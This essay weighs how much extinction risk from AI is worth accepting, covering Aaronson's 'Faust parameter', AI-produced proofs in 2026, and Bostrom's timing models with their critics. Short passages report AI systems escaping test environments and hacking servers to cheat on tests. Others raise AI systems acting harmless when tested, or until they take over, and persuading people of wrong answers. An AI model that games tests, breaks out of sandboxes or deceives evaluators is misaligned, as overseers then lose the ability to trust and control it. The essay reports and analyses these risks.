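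In his next post, Aaronson added what he called an emotional answer. He had spent his childhood fighting bullies and school administrators who held clever children back, and the advice to destroy a superintelligence before it could strike reminded him of them. He admitted that the cases differed. The comparison explains why refusal repelled him, but it isn't evidence of how a machine would behave.

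People who expect doom often rely on the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine could master moral philosophy and still care only about making paperclips. Aaronson thought such a machine possible but hard to produce, because education has tended to improve people's goals along with their abilities. If he is right, a machine that could answer the great questions would be less likely to kill everyone than an equally powerful but ignorant one. His best evidence was the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted the better scientists, but this is weak evidence about machines because both sides were human. One commenter replied that an AI might learn morality as a set of facts to look up, without ever caring about it.

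### The campaign against nuclear power

Aaronson said he thought constantly about one example, the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Activists feared weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste, and he had never read of one who had any doubts. In his account, they believed they were saving the future but were destroying it, because they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, which kept the world dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis.

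A commenter objected that the activists probably expected oil to run out soon anyway, so they could not have foreseen the result. This excuses the activists, but it also supports Aaronson's point that people who block a technology are often wrong about what will happen instead. He granted that his own verdict might be wrong too, since the activists would have saved civilization if global warming turned out to be all that prevented another ice age.

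The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks refusal does no harm, and it obviously applies to Jonas, who counted reactors among the apocalyptic threats. In the break-even formula, it is a reason to lower S, the value of staying on the present course, but it is little help in estimating C, the value of the catastrophe. A country can reverse its choice on nuclear power, either by building the reactors it rejected in 1980 or by shutting down the ones it built. Nobody could reverse an extinction, so the difference between wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing is much greater for AI than it was for nuclear power.

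Aaronson accepted tight restrictions on nuclear weapons because they kill millions, but as far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. He suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until some concrete harm reached, say, 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. For cars, that would be about 12 deaths a year worldwide. He also worried that if safety advocates called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening to them.

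A death toll is a sensible test for harms that build up gradually, but not for a small chance of extinction. A technology with a 2% chance of killing everybody will most likely kill nobody, and even if it did kill everybody, it would pass Aaronson's test until then.

### Pessimism about the alternative

Aaronson expected some readers to call him a naive optimist. He replied that he had been a pessimist about humanity long before the recent progress in AI, because of climate change, deforestation, war and the weakness of liberal democracy. He wrote that the Holocaust was and always would be the central event in his mental life. He didn't know whether AI could help with the other crises, but he wanted to see what happened when people tried.

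His view that AI was at least as likely to save humanity as to end it seems to make the decision easy. If those chances cancel out, AI would provide the answers without lowering humanity's overall chance of survival. Even someone with a Faust parameter of one in a million could then go ahead.

But in the same post he wrote that the overall chance of existential catastrophe, which he had thought high even before AI, had "certainly not gone down with the rise of AI". By his account, the volatility AI brought might have raised it, so the answers would still have to be worth whatever risk AI adds.

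The direct replies in 2023 did little to test whether they could. Zvi Mowshowitz asked about the forecast, not how much risk to tolerate. One commenter asked how "extreme caution" would differ from ordinary caution. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that a superintelligence need not pursue a single goal. He also doubted that an AI could pretend to be harmless without a slip until it took over, since current systems did nothing perfectly.

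### What the answers would be worth

"Be honest, wouldn't you like to find out?" Aaronson asked after listing his questions. He was appealing to the value of knowledge for its own sake. One way to measure that value is by how much of their life a person would give up for it. For someone who would otherwise live another forty years, a 2% risk of immediate death means losing 0.8 years on average, or nearly ten months. Someone who has worked on P versus NP for decades might gladly accept that loss, but in Aaronson's bargain the same risk falls on people who have never heard of the problem and might not give up a day for the answer.

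Knowledge also has uses, which might be worth far more to most people than the knowledge itself. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. One was a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the speedup was too small to matter. Still, he was confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many things to do with them, some of practical value.

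Some uses of this knowledge are harmful. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026) quotes a later Aaronson post in which he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had one or more undisclosed "bombshells" in cryptography, which protects bank transactions and state secrets. He had not seen the details and did not guess which systems were at risk.

The bargain's value also depends on whether people would eventually find the answers themselves. In November 2026 an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) thought humans would very likely have proved it given some more years. Suppose that people working alone would need 200 years to answer the great questions, that humanity would last 10,000 years, and that the answers would make the world 2% better for as long as people had them. The gamble then provides only 200 extra years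 of the benefit, and the break-even probability falls from 2% to about 0.04%. This correction matters little to someone who cares only about people alive today, because they would all be dead before people working alone found the answers.

At least one leading mathematician has made something like the opposite trade. In the summer of 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains the reasoning: if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. But Tsimerman also saw little future in the kind of research he enjoyed, so he may not have been giving up much.

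### Proofs that nobody had read

Under Aaronson's definition, people must "learn" the answers. In 2023 it was hard to say what would count as learning an answer that a machine had found. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made that question practical.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model, since early October, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent checkers confirmed that it was correct. Alpöge had tried to write a version in ordinary language but gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof did not answer it at all, according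 to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

His complaint concerned most of what made the proof valuable, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. The same holds for P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP are different at 96%. At that level of confidence, learning only "yes" or "no" provides on average about a quarter as much information as a coin toss. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old ones.

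Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* recounts that others soon compressed the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. On December 2 Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument, building on a simplification and a guide by other people (described in MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani*, 2026). It took twelve days for a proof that nobody could read to become one that specialists could begin to discuss.

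The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even finding a good approximate solution is hard. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof since about 2009, and OpenAI's October release included a proof. On the first night, she found it so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help, and she called its central construction "alien craziness". She then spent weeks on it with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, several other experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early November she explained the proof in a three-hour lecture, which did not cover one major part of the argument.

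Humans can therefore understand the results, but it takes time and few people can do it. At a month per result, one such team would need 31 years to work through all 372. Many teams can work at once, and AI can help them, but new proofs keep arriving. Aaronson wondered when, if ever, mathematicians would have time to digest everything.

Most people will never follow any of these proofs, but that can't disqualify them, since most people have never followed the great human proofs either. If "learning" required most people to follow a proof, Aaronson's bargain would be impossible to fulfill. A more reasonable requirement is that some people understand an answer well enough to explain its main idea to others and build on it. By that standard, humanity has begun to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true. In October, it had learned almost nothing from most of OpenAI's 372 results except that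 they were correct, and for some of those it didn't even have a computer-checked proof.

### One package or two

The bargain makes sense only if no harmless machine could supply the answers. In 2023 Aaronson argued that a language model smart enough to be terrifying would surely also be smart enough to prove deep theorems. The bargain requires the converse, that a model able to prove deep theorems must be terrifying, and this doesn't follow from his claim.

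In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converted the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The actual proof took an AI about six weeks. This doesn't refute Bostrom's story, which was a warning about badly specified goals rather than a forecast of what the proof would take, but it does show that an AI can supply an answer of this kind without causing a catastrophe.

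Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, drew a darker conclusion, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expected the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade, from a production line that might soon enrich it further. Gowers made a milder guess after OpenAI solved another famous problem in September. *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, by a *Wall Street Journal* columnist in Mint, reports his view that a model capable of that would be capable of lots of other things.

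This kind of intelligence may also not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the evidence from outside mathematics is not very comforting. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026), Aaronson noted that several AI systems had broken out of their testing environments and hacked into servers to steal data. As far as he knew, they had done it only to cheat on tests and had damaged no real-world infrastructure.

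Mathematical knowledge is the easiest benefit to separate from the danger, because nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program at the core of Lean checks proofs, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. An AI with terrible motives could get a false proof past all of them only by exploiting a flaw they shared.

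Physics has no such checker. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (small units of text) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and points out that physicists need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories. Even experiments can mislead for a long time. In *Terence Tao*, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was closer to the truth than Ptolemy's but predicted the positions of the planets less accurately.

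It isn't clear how to test an AI's answer about consciousness or why anything exists. People would have to judge the answer by how convincing they found it, and a dangerous AI might be very good at convincing them. So the remaining answers may be harder to obtain safely than those AI has already supplied.

### The bargain after the Riemann hypothesis

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but part of Aaronson's prize had arrived and humanity had survived. That should lower the risk a person will accept for the rest. On the earlier scale, extinction is 0, the present course is 100 and a world with all the answers is 102. If a quarter of the benefit has arrived, the present course is now worth 100.5, and the break-even probability of extinction falls from about 2% to about 1.5%. If existing models can keep proving theorems, the remaining mathematics is also no reason to build more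 dangerous ones, and the benefit of answers in physics and philosophy would have to be large enough to justify the risk.

The results also make the other answers seem closer. Some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October Tao had suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. This doesn't affect a Faust parameter as Aaronson defined it, because his thought experiment guarantees the answers. Real AI development doesn't, so someone who would accept a 2% risk for guaranteed answers should accept only about 0.5% for a one-in-four chance of getting them, but about 1.5% for a three-in-four chance. A person could therefore become willing to accept more risk in practice, even though fewer answers remain to be found.

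Surviving so far is weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought the risk of catastrophe by the end of 2026 was equally likely to be 2% or 50%. Survival should raise their confidence in the lower figure to about 66%. If they were instead undecided between 2% and 0.01%, survival should barely change their view, because they would have expected to survive in either case. The risk also continues. The Trinity physicists knew within moments that the atmosphere had not ignited, whereas the models that proved these theorems are still in use and companies are building stronger ones.

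Aaronson himself became much more frightened. In September 2025, he wrote that AI could get a researcher unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By May 2026, he did not know "whether to hope or dread" that AI would solve P versus NP (*Archive for May, 2026*). That September, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or comprehension, had already started. He conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he had been wrong. He also wondered, when he put his children to bed, what sort of future they could have.

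In October he wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to pace their progress and prevent a catastrophe. He still rejected the demand that the companies stop solving open problems, and thought this demand served mathematicians' careers more than the public. In late November, according to Freedom Bunker, he hoped the singularity would be "merely" one for people who work on hard math problems.

He doesn't appear to have revised the 0.02 in these posts, though he may have done so in one of the many interviews he gave that fall. His fear doesn't imply a revision either, since a person can be willing to accept the same level of risk as before and still want AI to slow down because the danger now looks greater.

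He later came to doubt the benefit, however. In 2023 he treated the answers as plainly worth having. In August 2026, after teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a summer camp, he asked, without answering, whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if getting it would destroy mathematics as a human practice. If the loss of that practice outweighed the answers, his Faust parameter would be zero.

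## The case for accepting a large risk for people alive today

Aaronson's bargain offers answers, which people don't need to stay alive. A person who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work) to let people live well past a hundred may accept a much higher risk to get it. Bostrom (2026) calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, on his simplest assumptions, building superintelligence immediately would raise the life expectancy of people now alive unless the chance that it killed them all exceeded about 97%.

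Bostrom had warned about existential risks for more than two decades, so this working paper startled many of his readers. He asks what timing would be best for people who already exist, and does not say that anyone should accept a 97% risk. Much of the dispute over the paper is about whether his question is worth answering separately.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares AI development to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this analogy to the one critics often use, Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe. Without surgery, the heart patient may live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterward,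 and whether a more skillful surgeon may soon be available.

The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book against building superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He expects a superintelligence that shared human aims to cure diseases, restore old people to youthful health and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

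Jonas used a similar analogy to reject the risky cure, but his patient was humanity as a species. Unlike any individual, the species may survive on palliatives for a very long time because children replace their parents.

Bostrom's analysis takes a person-affecting view, which judges a decision by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, so extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives. Bostrom leaves the analysis from an impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

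### From 40 years to 1,400

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years.

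With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even formula with success at 1,400, the present course at 40 and catastrophe at 0. If aging turned out to be incurable and success brought only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 1,400 years are an average. Under a constant death rate, about half of all people would die within 970 years, mostly from accidents and other causes unrelated to age. NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* notes that 1,400 years is more than eleven times the age of the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. In an interview on *The a16z Show*, released on November 19, 2026, Bostrom called a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years a "quite conservative lower bound". According to International Business Times UK's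 *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

For the choice between now and never, the limit hardly depends on the exact figure of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary. A life expectancy of 400 years gives a limit of 90%, and one of 14,000 years gives 99.7%. The limit depends much more on how many people get the treatment. If one person in ten received the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average after success would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred received it, the limit would be about 25%.

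The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. Several readers objected that a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude, or that whoever controlled the AI might mistreat everyone else. If such an outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the limit would be 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Since his percentages refer to extinction, the tolerable chance of building such an AI could be higher, and he thinks it could plausibly reach 100% on the model's assumptions.

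### Waiting for a better surgeon

People don't have to choose between now and never. They can delay the launch while researchers make the system safer, but some of them will die in the meantime. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year. If the launch comes after t years, the average person's expected remaining life is

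E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p₀(1 − g)^t).

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life. The best delay is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to 19% and raises the expectation to about 910 years, even though a fifth of the population dies waiting. Waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved. Another year of safety work would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of the population, would otherwise have lived through a successful launch.

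An early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If researchers halve the risk every year, the best delay from a starting risk of 50% is 3.9 years, because they soon remove most of the risk. If they reduce it by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because too many people would die before the improvement amounted to much. Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls slowly. For example, with a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay is 14 years. With no safety progress at all, the best choice in the model is to launch at once at a risk of 95% and never to launch at 99%.

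The delays are probably too short, however, because the model overstates how many people alive today would die during them. Bostrom represents 40 remaining years by a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, although most people die late in life. In a population of eight billion, that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. With a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for today's population growing older, the same formula gives a best delay of about 17 years in the example instead of 9.4, and a risk at launch of 8% instead of 19%. The lower death rate doesn't affect the 97% figure, which depends only on life expectancy.

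### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the thirty-first century is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3% a year. The 1,400 years then count for about 33 years of present life and the 40 years for about 18, so the limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay in most cases, because it reduces the value of the 1,400 years much more than the value of the 40 years people already expect to have.

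Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, a successful launch would be worth 65 discounted years, against 18 without a launch, and the limit on acceptable risk would rise to 72%. Further improvements have less and less effect on timing. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, doubling the quality of life reduces the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7, and a tenfold improvement reduces it to 4.1. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best delay would be 3.6 years, because a better life also makes it more important to survive the launch.

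The last adjustment is for diminishing marginal utility, since the thousandth extra year may add less value than the tenth. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this by raising the total number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means that extra years lose value faster. He takes a typical γ of 0.26 from surveys in health economics. With this value, the limit falls from 72% to 61%.

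The table applies his formulas to a starting risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Highest risk for launching now rather than never | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
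| Life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing value (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that these refinements change the results but don't overturn them. This is true of the right-hand column, but where safety progress is slow, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on two assumptions that reasonable people disagree about.

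The results depend even more on γ. At 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining life, which is close to the 50% risk in the coin flip that Bostrom expects most people to refuse. At 0.8, the limit for launching now rather than never would be about 23%. At 1 or above, no length of life could justify any risk of immediate death. The 0.26 figure comes from surveys about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value a thousand years.

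### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom drops the assumptions that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch superintelligence today. In the first phase, nobody has a system capable of superintelligence, so safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. The second phase begins when such a system exists but its developers have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can then study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

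He expects the risk to fall fastest at the start of this second phase. In his scenarios, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for weeks or months, then 25% a year for about a year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for several years, and finally to 2%. A pause is therefore most valuable just after the system exists, and its value soon declines.

With the discount rate and the doubled quality of life, but ignoring diminishing value, continuing the pause is worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds about 3% when it is falling by 70% a year. That threshold rises to 12% when the risk is falling by 25% a year, and to 37% at 5% a year. Suppose the fastest stage lasts three months and the next one a year. A system that starts with a 20% risk should then be deployed after about 13 months, when the risk is 12%. One that starts at 50% should be deployed after 15 months, when the risk is 28%. The best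 choice in the model can therefore be a short pause followed by deployment at a risk that most people would find terrifying.

If people can also speed up the first phase, doing so is often best, partly because they reach the productive part of the second phase sooner. In one case, where the system would by default be ready in five years, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward the capability, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. International Business Times UK describes the pause as a chance to deal with safety problems without postponing medical advances indefinitely.

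With safety tests, the best delay depends on the results. In the version with tests, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

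The best policy is then to launch early if the system repeatedly passes its tests and to keep working on it if it fails. In most cases the expected delay is short but above zero. Tests this crude can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the developers are willing to act on a failure. The model also assumes that a system's failure rate reflects how dangerous it is. A system that could recognize a test and behave well during it would pass too often, making passes much weaker evidence of safety than in Bostrom's calculation.

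Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of pause. He most favors one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are at most a few months apart. A government moratorium could last longer, but he worries that it might exempt the military or become permanent. A strict international prohibition would stop work from moving elsewhere, but enforcing it might lead toward tyranny. He also fears that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a long pause, so that AI would advance in a dangerous leap once the pause ended.

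These are plausible ways for a pause to fail, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He gives only a sentence or two to the possible side benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research. He also says little about how haste in the first phase could go wrong. A race to develop advanced AI could leave the winner with no lead over its rivals, and so no time to deploy the AI slowly.

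### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument for building superintelligence quickly weakens if people can live much longer without it. Critics objected that Bostrom presented only two options, rushing to build it or letting everyone alive today die, when ordinary medicine, narrower AI tools or preserving brains after death might also save people.

In one version of Bostrom's model, a breakthrough cuts the death rate to one in 1,400 a year as soon as the capable system exists, before anyone deploys it. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically so, partly because safety gains still come early. With a 1.5% rate, it becomes much longer where the risk is high. Bostrom also suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since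 most of them could expect to live to see it. If near-superintelligent systems instead make the world more dangerous and the death rate doubles, the best pause is somewhat shorter.

One critic replied that Bostrom never estimates the probability of such a breakthrough, although he concedes that it could greatly change the best launch date. The complaint is fair, given that the paper models safety progress in eight scenarios. The omission matters more for deciding how long to wait than for deciding whether to launch at all. If people had a 10% chance of reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence, their average expectation without it would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would still be 87%. But few people seriously propose never launching. The debate is mainly about how long to wait, and even a modest chance of better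 medicine is a reason to wait longer.

In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people now alive. He thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which gave him another reason to want any pause to come as late as possible. He also saw a decent chance that existing methods of cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of later revival, already preserve enough for this to work. But almost nobody signs up, and he doubted that this would change.

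### Whose preferences the model counts

*Full speed ahead!*, by Häggström, is the sharpest published attack. Häggström ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, and he accepts that a well-designed superintelligence could greatly extend life. But he thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%, and would find the question absurd.

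This is a guess about other people's answers, but it points to a gap in the model. Bostrom's formulas count years of life and their quality, but people also want other things. One reader listed happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but he judges that its effects roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. The model omits the preferences of people who want humanity to continue after their own death, even though those people exist.

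A defender of the model could say that people misjudge their own interests, and Bostrom notes that stated preferences may reflect mistaken beliefs or a wish to sound respectable. Häggström considers this reply paternalistic. He accepts some paternalism, but not exposing people to a 95% risk of death for a chance at radically longer lives. He also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent.

Bostrom argues that life remains precious in old age, citing a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study supports his argument well, but it is harder to reconcile with the assumption that a healthier life would be worth twice as much per year, because most of the patients were unwilling to trade much time for health. They were also choosing between guaranteed outcomes,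 so their answers are weak evidence of what gambles they would take.

Including the omitted preferences can cut the acceptable risk by two-thirds, even if people care only mildly about humanity's survival. One reader supposed that people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, that sacrifice would extend the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. This result doesn't depend on any view about the value of trillions of future lives.

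### How plainly the paper states its assumptions

Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility. If readers object to the conclusions, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what a person-affecting view implies. But Bostrom chose to publish this analysis before the one about future generations, and Häggström fears that politicians and AI executives will treat this first analysis as a guide to policy. He worries in particular that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who already wants to press ahead.

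The paper's wording gives critics some grounds for complaint. Bostrom specifies the person-affecting view in his abstract and conclusion, and he states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he calls the surgery analogy the appropriate one without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count, and he neither argues for this view nor discusses its weaknesses. One commenter found this misleading and compared the view to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone who stood between him and his goal. Other readers objected that many people hold person-affecting views out of altruism, because they think helping existing people matters more than creating new ones.

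Bostrom replied that the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, had stated the restriction. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he endorsed all things considered, but that it might still deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible ethical theory has some votes. He had earlier written several papers from the impersonal view alone, and thought it healthy for philosophers to study one theory at a time. He had planned to include the impersonal analysis in this paper, but left it out because of length and admitted that he might never write it.

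Bostrom gave much the same answer to *Wired*, whose interviewer objected that after extinction no more people would be born. He said that this had concerned him greatly, but that the paper asked what would be best for "the currently existing human population", according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. This answer is enough to defend the mathematics, but the result covers only one of several relevant considerations, so it is useful as a guide to action only to someone who has also looked at the others.

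In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to interpret the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under this interpretation, the simple model treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. A reader in the online discussion thought almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. He added that the 97% chance of extinction is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

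Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He also thought that a lottery that kills people might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were identical. But if how the deaths come about matters morally, life expectancy can't determine whether a risk is acceptable in any version of the model.

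If the best delay under the model is three years, then a year later the best remaining delay is two, because a year of safety work has reduced the risk. The same reader worried that it would still be three years, and that the launch would be postponed forever. In a footnote, Bostrom describes how people might keep postponing it anyway. If healthy middle-aged people always control the decision, each generation of them may prefer to leave the launch to the next.

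### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, would go further than Bostrom. He argues for accepting more risk in return for faster progress as a general policy, and he treats the person-affecting analysis as much more than one view among several to be weighed. In his view, people should usually do what benefits the billions who are alive now or soon will be, rather than give them almost no weight because of speculation about what may happen in millions of years.

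Others in the discussion supported this position with evidence about how people behave. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, households save little for distant descendants, and political debate is mostly about the living. Even on climate change, voters have tended to put cheap fuel ahead of the future. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. Both sides have a point, since people may discount the future heavily and still be horrified by the prospect of human extinction.

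If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, then about 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, die for each year it is delayed. Someone who counts only existing people, and thinks they would all share in the benefits, should therefore accept up to about 0.8 percentage points of additional extinction risk to have superintelligence a year sooner. That limit rises to Aaronson's 2% for having it two and a half years sooner, and to about eight points for a decade.

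Those risks are large by the standards of Compton or Kent, but they are far below the 97% that would be acceptable if the alternative were never having superintelligence. A company could not justify adding five percentage points of risk to beat its rivals by six months on these grounds, even if future generations counted for nothing.

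## How much a far richer or longer life is worth

The risk a person will accept for a large benefit depends partly on how quickly the benefit's value levels off as it grows. An AI that made everyone rich could justify a large gamble if people with a hundred times today's income would be far better off than people with ten times, but not if they would hardly notice the difference. Economists use a single number to describe how quickly the value levels off. In one leading model, raising that number from 1 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from about one in three to about one in fifty.

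### The curvature of utility

Most of these models use a utility function with "constant relative risk aversion". If c is what a person consumes in a year, that year is worth

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is exactly 1. Being dead counts as 0, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The number γ is the curvature. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on the timing of decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, defines it as the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of resources falls when resources grow by 1%. (Bostrom's 0.26 measured something else, how fast extra years of life lose value.)

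At a curvature of 0, an extra dollar is worth as much to a billionaire as to a poor person. At 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar, so every doubling adds the same amount of utility. At 2, doubling cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth. Readers can estimate their own curvature by imagining a coin flip that will either double or halve their income for life. Someone with a curvature of 1 is indifferent, and someone below 1 takes the flip. Someone at 2 would accept a pay cut of up to a fifth to avoid it.

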